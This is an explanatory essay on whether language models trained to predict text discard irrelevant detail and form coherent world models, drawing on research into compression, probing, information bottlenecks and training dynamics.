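# Whether Language Models Discard Detail and Abstract as a Coherent World Model Requires

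## What discarding, abstraction and a coherent world model mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them mainly to predict text, yet the finished models can answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about why this works. Some think that to predict text well, a model must discard most of the detail in its training text, keep the facts and rules behind it, and organise these into an internal model of the world the text describes. Others think the network stores memorised passages and narrow rules of thumb, which work on familiar text and fail elsewhere. In a 2022 survey reported in Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only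 on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What training changes

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The training text supplies the token that really came next, and the loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: about 1.2 bits if the next word was "all", about 2.7 if it was "your", and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. Averaged over a text of *T* predictions, where *w* stands for the tokens in order, this gives

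$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

This number is also the average code length per token that a compression program would need to store the text using the model, which is why people call language models compressors.

The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and a large model has billions of them. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No step of this procedure is specific to streets, people or chess. Developers usually add two more stages, one that uses instructions paired with good responses and one that uses people's preferences between two responses, but most of what a model learns about the world comes from this first stage of training.

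The weights stay fixed after training, but the representation varies from prompt to prompt. It consists of a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. The network computes each vector from that token and the ones before it.

### Three places to discard information

"Subtraction" here means throwing information away. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares it to a JPEG photograph, which takes up 3 megabytes instead of the raw image's 25 because the format drops fine variations of colour that human eyes hardly register. What the format can safely drop depends on who will look at the picture. Similarly, what a language model can drop depends on its training goal, so information is worth keeping if it helps to predict the next token.

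A model can discard information in its representation of a single input. For example, when a model reads a route through a city, its vector at the last turn might hold the traveller's position but nothing about the order of the turns. This loss affects only that prompt, and the same weights may well preserve the order if a prompt opens by asking for it.

Training also determines what stays in the weights, which don't have room for everything in the training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cite a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. They trained small networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for the larger model, its weights can store roughly one bit per 500 tokens of training text. They also distinguish between retaining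 information about particular passages and retaining information about the process that generates such passages. For example, a model that gives the right value of 2 to the power 100 may have memorized it from the training text or may have learned to multiply.

After training, developers can also deliberately remove parts of a model or content it has learned. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers, usually to reduce the compute or memory needed to run the model. Unlearning changes the weights to remove chosen content, such as private data, or to stop the model from using it.

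Evidence about whether a model discards detail in one of these places is weak evidence about the others. A model's weights may retain nothing about any single taxi ride in the training data, while its activations still carry every turn of a ride in the prompt through to the last layer. Training drops information according to its effect on the loss. An engineer who deletes the smallest weights is selecting by size instead, and may remove relevant information.

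### States, and two demands on a world model

Abstraction requires not only discarding detail but also treating different inputs as the same case when they share what matters, and keeping the others apart. A street map leaves out potholes but shows which streets meet. That suits a driver but not a crew repairing potholes, so which details are irrelevant depends on the questions one wants to answer. A system can also discard a lot and keep the wrong details. Mitchell describes a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions that tended to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers and malignancy went together in its training photographs.

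"World model" is an even looser term. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means a learned simulator that predicts how an environment responds to actions, but people also apply it to video generators that don't model actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes discarding in its definition, under which a model of the physical world compresses data from cameras and other sensors, keeping causal structure and dropping incidental details of lighting and viewpoint. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator, where each step can be used to answer questions that the previous one can't.

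A world model, in the sense useful for language models, is an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules that lead from one state to another. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, for example, it includes the position on the board and whose turn it is. A world model is coherent if it gives the same answers for the same state, regardless of how that state came about or what the task is.

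In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) split coherence into two requirements and turn them into formal tests. A model must treat histories that lead to the same state alike, because exactly the same continuations are valid after each. It must also distinguish histories that lead to different states, because some continuation is valid after one but not the other.

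### East, north and north, east

A traveller starts at the south-west corner of a four-by-four grid of street corners and moves one block at a time. The text records only the direction of each move. "East, north" ends one block east and one block north of the start, at (1,1). "North, east" ends there too, while "east, east, north" ends at (2,1). All four directions are legal at both corners. But the traveller can go east twice from (1,1) and only once from (2,1), because the first move east from (2,1) reaches the edge of the grid.

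Now compare three predictors, each of which carries forward only what it has kept.

One predictor keeps the whole route, so in principle it has the information to give the right answer two moves later. But it treats every route as a separate case. Suppose the training text often contains "east, north, east, east" but never shows what follows "north, east". The predictor can then continue correctly after "east, north" but has no basis for an answer after "north, east", although both routes lead to the same corner. The number of cases also grows quickly with route length: 2 routes of two moves reach (1,1), 16 routes of four moves do, and 140 of six. This predictor keeps different states apart, but it discards too little to treat equal states alike.

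Another predictor discards too much because it keeps only the list of legal turns. That sorts the sixteen corners into nine classes, with the four inner corners together in one. The predictor correctly treats "east, north" and "north, east" as the same case, and it is always right about the very next move. But it also treats "east, east, north" as the same case, although that route leads to (2,1) and the other two lead to (1,1). After one more "east", a second "east" is legal on only one of these routes. The predictor must make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

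The last predictor keeps only the traveller's current corner, stored as two small numbers. A move east adds one to the first number, and the other moves update the numbers in the same way. It predicts that a second "east" is legal after either of the two short routes but not after the long one. It discards the right amount for questions about where the traveller can go, because the information it loses, such as which way the traveller set out, doesn't affect the answer.

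*Computational Mechanics*, a 1999 paper on the theory of prediction, constructs states in the same way. It first groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation, as the second predictor does if the traveller picks at random among legal turns. It then splits the groups by looking two observations ahead, then three, until no further split is possible. The remaining groups are the states. On the sixteen-corner grid, looking two moves ahead is enough to distinguish all the corners.

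Which details belong to the state depends on the rules. If the city bans U-turns, a traveller who arrived heading north cannot turn south, and one who arrived heading east cannot turn west. "East, north" and "north, east" then lead to the same corner but different states, so the right predictor has to keep the last turn as well as the corner. If people who set out east also tend to carry on east, the first turn helps to predict what comes next in the text, even though it doesn't affect which turns are possible.

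A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can also process the whole route again at every step and work out the legal turns afresh, which the second predictor cannot do. Vafa and colleagues prove that if it makes no errors on any route, it has recovered the complete set of legal sequences. Near-perfect accuracy proves much less. The researchers describe a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 disks high, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. In this game, a program that ignores the board and allows all seven columns names a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

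Dalla Riva (2026) proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that an encoding of states permits the lowest possible loss exactly when it merges only states that the training text never distinguishes. Merging too much therefore raises the lowest achievable loss, while keeping needless distinctions does not. The simplest encoding that permits the lowest loss merges everything it can, as the corner predictor does, but the theorem does not show whether training finds it.

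### Representing a structure and using it

A network might hold the traveller's corner somewhere in its vectors and still produce its answers by other means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the difference precise. Cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, *f*₁, turns the input into a representation, and the second part, *f*₂, turns the representation into the output. Let *w* be the true situation, *α*(*w*) the text that reports it, and *φ*(*w*) a simplified description of it, such as the corner. The representation contains a world model if some simple function *g*, usually a linear one, recovers the description:

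$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice, *g* is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from the vectors, and the two sides need only agree approximately. Li and colleagues consider only states and leave the effects of actions for later work.

They add two conditions to rule out trivial successes. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function computes the description directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none computes it from the output. The first condition matters in the street grid, where the corner is the number of easts minus wests and of norths minus souths, so a linear function of the raw text already yields it. Finding the corner in a network's vectors with a probe would therefore be almost no evidence of what the network had worked out.

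A network can have a learned and emergent world model without using it. Suppose the vector has two parts, with the corner in the first, and *f*₂ reads only the second. The probe succeeds even though the output never depends on the corner. To show that the network uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when that neuron was held at zero and positive ones when it was held at one.

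For Li and colleagues, correct predictions are not enough to show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences, and they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by outputs alone, so a complete table would meet their definition. The disagreement shrinks in domains where possible histories far outnumber anything a table could hold, because correct answers on new histories must then come from something more compact.

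Large language models can represent a structure without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a small grid and gave models a list of the words visited on a random walk over it. As the list grew, the vectors for neighbouring words moved closer together, and the grid became visible in them. The prompt then gave a few examples of a rule, such as "move two cells down", and asked for one more. Four openly available models scored only about 40% on the sixteen-word grid. Some passed 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal part in the response and "inert" if it can be decoded but plays no such part. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have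 since replaced, also failed on the grids, though their vectors are not open to inspection.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, added complete worked examples before the same task, each with the words arranged differently. Accuracy rose, but in the three models they examined most closely, a probe retrained for each number of examples recovered the grid about as well with no examples as with 32. They then erased the grid from the vectors and compared the damage with that from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. The answers depended more on the grid when the prompt contained worked examples. The researchers attributed only part of the accuracy gain to greater use of the grid, because the examples also helped models rule out wrong candidates. The probe score stayed about level while use of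 the grid increased, so a probe score alone cannot measure use.

### What the evidence has to settle

Does a falling loss push a model to represent the corner, or will representing the route or the list of legal turns do nearly as well? What do the representations of language models drop, and is it the irrelevant part? Does a model give the same answer for two routes to the same state, and does it distinguish between different states? If a model has learned some structure, does it still use that structure when the task changes? Do general rules replace stored cases as training goes on, and can today's models find the rule in a problem when irrelevant detail surrounds it? When someone deletes weights, or a single piece of knowledge, does the rest stay coherent? And how much of what holds for a small network trained only on street directions or board-game moves also holds for a large language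 model?

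## Why good prediction and compression need not yield the right abstraction

The usual argument for expecting a world model from next-token prediction is that a model that predicts text well can also compress it into few bits, and that the shortest description of a text should capture whatever produced it. The first claim is a theorem, but the link between short descriptions and the right abstraction is much weaker, and a few small calculations show where it fails.

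### The loss is a file size

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is the training loss before averaging. The left-hand side is the number of bits an ideal code would use for the text, and arithmetic coding comes very close to that number.

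Arithmetic coding stores a text as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides that interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part assigned to the actual first token. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues this way to the end of the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". The model assigns "A" a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.45. It then assigns "I" a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the encoder picks a number inside the remaining interval and writes it in binary, here as 0101010. A decoder with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and choosing, at each step, the token whose interval contains the number. The width of the final interval equals the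 probability of the text, and specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits, with at most two bits of overhead for the entire text, whatever its length.

The average length has two parts. If *D* is the true distribution of texts and *M* the model's, then

$$\text{expected bits} \approx H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,M)$$

Here *H*, the entropy, is the average code length of the texts under the true probabilities, and no model can achieve a shorter average. The second term is the extra length caused by the model's errors, and training can reduce only this term.

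In 2023, Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although it was trained mostly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, which was smaller than the image format PNG made them. These figures don't include the size of the model.

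They also did the reverse, turning a compressor into a predictor. Any compressor can be used this way, by giving higher probability to continuations that add fewer bits to the compressed file. When they used gzip to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) has since proved that the compressors that convert into good predictors are the order-preserving ones. In an order-preserving compressor, if one text comes before another in alphabetical order, its code also comes before the other's. One can turn a predictor whose expected loss on whole texts is within *δ* bits of the best possible into an order-preserving compressor within *δ* + 2 bits of the best possible. One can also turn an order-preserving compressor within *δ* bits of the best possible into a predictor within *δ* bits.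 Both constructions run efficiently.

Order matters because a next-token probability depends on all the texts that begin with a given prefix. Those texts are adjacent in alphabetical order, and an order-preserving code keeps their codewords adjacent too, so a quick search can find where the block begins and ends. A code that doesn't preserve order can scatter them. Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as cryptographers widely believe, then some sources of text have a fast and perfect compressor, yet every fast predictor has an excess loss on them that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

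Arithmetic coding preserves order, so the equivalence between prediction and compression covers language models. But it relates probabilities to code lengths, regardless of how the model computes those probabilities. Two models that assign identical probabilities compress a text to the same size, even if one contains a street map and the other a huge table of routes.

### Text as a projection of the world

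Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case for a stronger claim in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever concedes that training may look like learning "just statistical correlations in text", but argues that to compress those correlations really well, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". On this view, text is a projection of the world, and better prediction recovers more of that world.

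Sutskever's example is a detective novel in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and announces the culprit's name. A model can predict from grammar and common phrases that a name comes next, but it has to have followed the clues to give the right name a high probability.

Some evidence supports the argument. Sutskever cites the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and others, 2024) found that how well language models compress text correlates closely with their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Better predictors therefore tend to be more capable, but the correlation doesn't show how they represent anything. Sutskever has since become less optimistic, at least about generalization, and says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

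A version of Sutskever's claim can be proved in the limit of perfect prediction. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered every legal sequence if it is never wrong about which tokens can legally come next. Their proof covers any domain that a finite automaton can describe, meaning one with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of an automaton in its smallest form, some continuation is accepted from one state but not the other. That continuation may be long, though, and a predictor that confuses the two states makes no mistakes until it occurs.

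Their Connect-4 game with 1,000 rows is an extreme example. The state is the number of disks in each of the seven columns. A predictor that ignores the state and gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves unless a column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so 1,000⁷ of the 1,001⁷ possible boards, or 99.3%, have no full column.

If the players choose at random among the open columns, the guesser and a predictor that tracks the board perfectly have the same loss until a column fills up. Until then, neither can do better than assigning each column a probability of 1/7, which gives a loss of 2.81 bits per move. When the first column fills, the perfect predictor's loss drops to 2.58 bits because it can rule that column out. Any two boards with fewer than 500 disks in every column allow the same moves for at least the next 500 turns.

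One can object that this example is contrived, because the game's rules hardly ever depend on the state. If skilled players were trying to get four in a row, the position would influence nearly every move, and a predictor that ignored it would have a much higher loss from the start. So the pressure to represent the state depends on how often the state affects the text. Some distinctions affect ordinary text constantly, while others almost never do.

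### What a rare distinction is worth

Suppose some distinction matters at one token in 10,000, and a model that misses it has one extra bit of loss there. Its average loss goes up by 0.0001 bits per token.

Sutskever's example of a detective novel gives an even smaller number. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that can list the suspects but can't use the plot to choose among them needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode the culprit's name. A model that can identify the culprit from the plot needs almost none. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is about 0.00003 bits per token.

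*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured how well the open Qwen3 models compress news articles published a year after the models' release. The version with 4 billion weights needed 0.656 bits per byte, and the version with 14 billion needed 0.599. At about four bytes per token, the difference is roughly 0.2 bits per token. The missed distinction adds only about 1/2,000 of that to the loss, too little to notice in a loss curve.

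A distinction that saves only 0.0001 bits per token could still be well worth learning, because over 15 trillion tokens of training text it would save 1.5 billion bits. If the rule behind the distinction fits into a few thousand bits, storing it saves several hundred thousand times as many bits as it uses, so a perfect compressor of the training set would include it. Whatever a model needs to solve the crime on the last page, such as keeping track of who knew what, also helps it predict many other sentences. A model is most likely to miss isolated distinctions, such as whether one particular side street is one-way.

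But gradient descent isn't a perfect compressor. The rare distinction affects about a hundred tokens in a batch of a million, and every other error in the batch also influences the weights. Whether the network learns the distinction depends on the network's size, how long training lasts and which other patterns it can learn more easily, and the loss can be low either way.

### Structure and noise

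Another problem with total code length as a measure of understanding is that it adds up two very different things. For example, a city might have 64 street corners, some with a traffic light and some without, in no particular pattern. A file lists 1,000 visits to corners chosen at random, and each record gives the corner (6 bits) and whether it has a light (1 bit). Written out in full, the file takes 7,000 bits. A shorter description starts with a 64-bit table of which corners have lights and then lists only the corner for each visit, which takes 6,000 bits, for a total of 6,064.

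A file of 6,064 coin flips has the same code length, apart from a few bits for describing the format, but contains nothing to learn.

The better description of the city is a two-part code. It minimizes the length of a model *H* plus the length of the data *x* given that model:

$$L(x)=\min_{H}\big[L(H)-\log_2 P(x\mid H)\big]$$

In the city, the model takes 64 bits and the noise takes 6,000, while the coin flips are all noise. The code also discards any detail that takes more bits to describe than it saves. An extra corner that comes up once in 10,000 records, for example, would take one bit in the table and save an average of a tenth of a bit in a file of 1,000 records, so the shortest description leaves it out. In a file of a million records, the entry would save about 100 bits, so it belongs in the table. Whether a compressor should keep the corner therefore depends on the amount of data,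 not on how much the corner matters to someone driving through it.

The Kolmogorov structure function traces the whole trade-off. For a budget of *α* bits, it considers every set *S* that contains the data *x* and that some program of at most *α* bits can describe. It then gives the number of bits needed to pick out *x* from the smallest such set:

$$h_x(\alpha)=\min_{S}\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}$$

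where *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program for *S*. In the city of 64 corners, with almost no budget, the function stands at 7,000. Each bit spent on the table then brings it down by about 16 on average, because each corner appears about 16 times. At 64 bits it reaches 6,000, and from there each further bit can save only one, since all that remains is to memorize individual visits. The bend in the curve marks where structure ends and noise begins.

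Training a language model minimizes the bits needed to encode the data, but not the bits needed to encode the weights, whose number the developers fix beforehand. When Greene includes the weights, the smallest Qwen3 model goes from 0.80 bits per byte on a megabyte of news to 4,801, and it would need almost 3 gigabytes of similar text to beat an ordinary compression program. Counting the weights this way overstates how much the model has learned, though, because a sender could transmit the training program instead and let the receiver repeat the training on each piece of text as it arrives. The whole text then takes a number of bits equal to the area under the loss curve, regardless of the number of weights.

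Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build on that idea. They object that *K* allows a program unlimited running time, while every real learner has a limited amount of computation. So they look for the program *P* that gives the shortest two-part code among those that run within a time limit *T*:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}$$

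The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data *X*, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks random to such a learner. Epiplexity can be roughly estimated as the area under a network's loss curve and above its final loss. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, but both methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

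Cellular automata show that better prediction need not mean more learned structure. These are rows of black and white cells that all update at once, each by a fixed rule that depends on the colours of the cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the models learned far more structure than under either of the other rules, although their loss was lowest under rule 15.

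Rule 30 is also a problem for Sutskever's argument. Eight bits are enough to specify any of these rules, yet the models did not recover the one behind the data, because predicting its results took more computation than they had. A learner with limited computation may even benefit from learning something other than the true process. In Conway's Game of Life, a similar automaton on a two-dimensional grid, an observer who cannot simulate every cell can still learn to recognize the shapes that emerge and how they move. This knowledge is useful and compact, although it is not part of the rules that generated the data.

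Finzi and colleagues also found a higher loss alongside more learned structure in chess. They trained networks on the same games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. The networks that got the board first had to work out how the game could have led to it. With enough compute, they had both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. The researchers had expected this order to force a deeper understanding of the board, and the result is consistent with that. But epiplexity measures only how much structure a model has learned, so a hundred bits about spelling conventions count the same as a hundred bits about which streets connect.

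### Predicting every leaf

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the training goal itself is wrong. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who may need to anticipate what nearby cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of individual leaves on roadside trees. A generative model has to predict the input itself, so it must account for the leaves too. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) adds that the world is only partly predictable, and that assigning a probability to every possible future is intractable when the data are continuous and high-dimensional, as in video.

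LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present, such as a segment of video, into a representation, and another does the same for what comes next. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first. The error is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the networks can reduce it by leaving unpredictable details out of the representation. LeCun (2026) writes that they "can ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details".

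JEPAs can also ignore too much. If their networks represent every input by the same vector, prediction is perfect but the representation is useless. JEPAs therefore need something besides the prediction error to keep different inputs apart. As before, the representation must merge inputs that are equivalent and separate those that aren't.

The objection only partly carries over to text, where pure noise is not really the problem. A language model predicting a coin flip can give each outcome a probability of one half, which adds one bit of loss but takes up hardly any weights. A list of probabilities over a vocabulary is also easy to write down, unlike a distribution over all possible video frames. In LeCun's slides, the claim of unworkability is about images, video and similar data.

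The details that cause trouble are both predictable and irrelevant. In text, they may include a newspaper's house style, the boilerplate at the foot of a web page, or the tendency of travellers who set out east to keep going east. Saving a bit on any of these lowers the loss exactly as much as saving a bit on the traveller's position, so LeCun's complaint applies to language models too on this point.

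One reply is that writers have already discarded much of the detail. Someone who writes "the car in front braked" has left out the leaves, the light and the colour of the car. A model trained on such sentences therefore learns from data that people have filtered for what they thought worth mentioning. Finzi and colleagues note that pre-training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than pre-training on images, and they partly attribute this to a difference in epiplexity. This is roughly what one would expect if text contained less incidental detail.

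Writers leave out details such as the leaves on a tree, but they add phrasing, hedges and typing errors, and web text also contains passwords, file paths and other strings with nothing to learn in them. Writers also leave out what every reader already knows, which may be just what a world model needs. Even a description without needless detail is not the same as a state of the world. The text "east, north" gives a traveller's moves through a city but not the corner where the traveller ends up, so the model has to work that out.

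### What minimizing the loss does guarantee

The strongest positive result so far comes from Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They ask whether a model trained to predict one token at a time also gets longer stretches right. They use a distinguisher, a test that takes a prefix and the next *k* tokens and outputs 0 or 1. It might check whether the next 20 turns of a route use only streets that exist. If the test flags 7% of the model's continuations and none of the real ones, its advantage is 0.07. A model is *ε*-indistinguishable from the training text if no test up to a certain size has an advantage above *ε*, averaged over prefixes from real documents.

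Their theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. For any window *k*, tolerance *ε* and limits on the size and running time of the tests, minimizing the next-token loss yields an *ε*-indistinguishable network with probability at least 0.9, after trying only two network sizes. The required network size grows polynomially with *k*, 1/*ε* and the size of the tests, but doesn't depend on document length.

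The proof uses any successful test to build a better model. Suppose a test has advantage *α* against the network. A slightly larger network can then run the old one, go through the possible *k*-token continuations and lower the probability of those the test flags. This reduces the loss by at least *α*²/4*k* per token. So if the best network of the next size up reduces the loss by less than *ε*²/4*k*, no test of the permitted kind can have an advantage above *ε*. The argument doesn't require knowing what the tests are. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, large improvements can happen at only a limited number of sizes, and a randomly chosen starting size will probably avoid them.

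If a small network can check a derivation, a larger network that minimizes the loss will produce derivations that nearly always pass the check, provided they fit in the context window. This answers the worry that small errors accumulate over long outputs.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet, though. With a window of 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold *ε*²/4*k* is 0.000025 in natural-log units, or about 0.00004 bits per token. That is less than half the loss added by missing the rare distinction above, so training would have to get very close to the minimum. The theorem assumes that training reaches the minimum and does not show that gradient descent does so. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training data is needed, and they do not cover transformers.

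Running time is the biggest difficulty. The network may need time exponential in the length of the window, because the construction tries every possible continuation. This seems unavoidable for some texts. A small test can verify the end of "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by multiplying, but no known efficient method can produce such factors when the numbers are large enough.

Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound that doesn't use this machinery. If a model's loss is within 0.0001 bits per token of the entropy, no test on a 100-token window can have an advantage above about 6 percentage points, however large the test is. But nobody knows the entropy of text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) treats better compressors as giving better estimates of it, and the best text compressors are themselves large language models, so there is no independent way to measure how far a model's loss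 is from the entropy.

Even if every assumption holds, indistinguishable output doesn't guarantee that the model has recovered the set of states. It comes fairly close for common routes: if two of them lead to the same corner and the model continues both almost as real travellers do, its continuations of the two are almost the same. But the theorem doesn't constrain what the network represents internally, and the model can treat two states as one if they differ only after more than *k* tokens. In tall Connect-4, telling two half-empty boards apart can take a window of more than 500 moves.

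The averaging over prefixes matters most. If a distinction is relevant after only one prefix in 10,000, a model can get it wrong every time and give a test an advantage of at most 0.0001. A prompt that sends the traveller on a detour absent from the training routes isn't included in the average.

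## What language models discard from their internal representations

A low loss doesn't show which details of a text survive in a model's vectors, so some researchers have tried to measure how many bits of information about the input the vectors contain. Others compare the vectors with human categories, or train probes to find which parts of a situation the vectors encode.

### The information bottleneck

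Let *X* be the input, such as the route so far, *Y* what the model has to predict, and *Z* the representation. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed that a good representation minimizes

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The objective penalises each bit of information the representation keeps about the input and rewards each bit it keeps about the target *Y*, with *β* setting the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. If *β* is close to zero, the best representation maps all inputs to a single point, but if *β* is very large, it keeps everything that helps to predict *Y* and still drops the rest.

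Suppose the traveller on the street grid makes two moves from the south-west corner, each east or north with equal probability. A representation of the whole route holds 2 bits, because there are four equally likely routes. A representation of the corner reached holds 1.5 bits, because "east, north" and "north, east" end at the same place. If later moves depend only on that corner, both representations predict them equally well, so representing just the corner is better by half a bit for any *β*.

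The training loss does not reward discarding detail, and nobody trains ordinary language models on the bottleneck objective. The theory makes the bold claim that normal training still ends up near that objective's solution.

In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that training would have two phases. During fitting, the representation gains information about the target. Once the training error levels off, compression begins, and the representation loses information about the input that isn't needed to predict the target. They expected compression to produce representations that work well on new inputs. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small feed-forward networks in 2017.

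Later work cast doubt on how general this was. In 2019, Saxe and others showed that the compression phase can come from the choice of nonlinearity, the function each unit applies to its input (recounted in Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, *Learning Is Forgetting*, 2026). A function that flattens out at large values maps many different activations to almost the same number, whatever the network has learned. Goldfeld and others found the same year that networks don't necessarily need compression to generalize.

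The definition is also a problem, because a network without randomness almost never maps two different inputs to exactly the same vector. In principle, one could recover the input from the vector, so the exact *I*(*X*;*Z*) would hardly fall. The estimate of it falls because it treats nearby vectors as the same. In this kind of measurement, a network "discards" information when it moves vectors so close together that a coarse estimate can't distinguish them.

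### Compression during the training of OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues took these measurements on large language models. They mainly used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers also published copies of the weights from many points during training. The estimator, which Conklin had developed earlier, works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model and collect the vector for every token at every layer.
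2. Scale each vector to length one, so that only its direction counts.
3. Pick 100 random directions as reference points. Split each vector among them in shares that add up to one, with larger shares for the points closest to it in direction.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100, so that 1 means the vectors spread evenly over the reference points and 0 means they all sit at one.
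5. Do the same for each group of vectors with the same label, such as all the vectors at the word "street". If they point in similar directions, the entropy of the group is low.
6. Subtract the average entropy within groups from the overall entropy, and average over layers.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$I(X;Z)=\mathcal{H}(Z)-\sum_{x}P(X=x)\,\mathcal{H}(Z\mid X=x)$$

The researchers call information about the input "complexity", and its label is the current token or the last two, three or four tokens. They call information about the target "expressivity", and its label is the same number of tokens after the current one. The shares depend on a temperature, which the researchers adjust to the length of a model's vectors so that models of different widths are comparable. Older methods sort every coordinate of every vector into bins, which would need far too much memory for a model with 32 billion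 weights. Using 50 reference points instead of 100 changed the values but not the pattern over time.

In the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, the vectors first gained information about the following tokens. Then, for most of the training run, they slowly lost information about the current token while expressivity stayed about level. This second phase began roughly when the loss started to flatten, as the theory predicts. The model with 32 billion weights followed a similar path. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted away from optimal compression.

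Size alone probably doesn't explain this failure. A 1.4-billion-weight model from another family, Pythia, went through both phases, but it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo 2 model. The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model was still expanding its representations late in training, apparently for lack of data. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that compression requires enough weights for the complexity of the data, although the two families differ in other ways.

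The researchers summarize how well a model compresses in a ratio they call optimality:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

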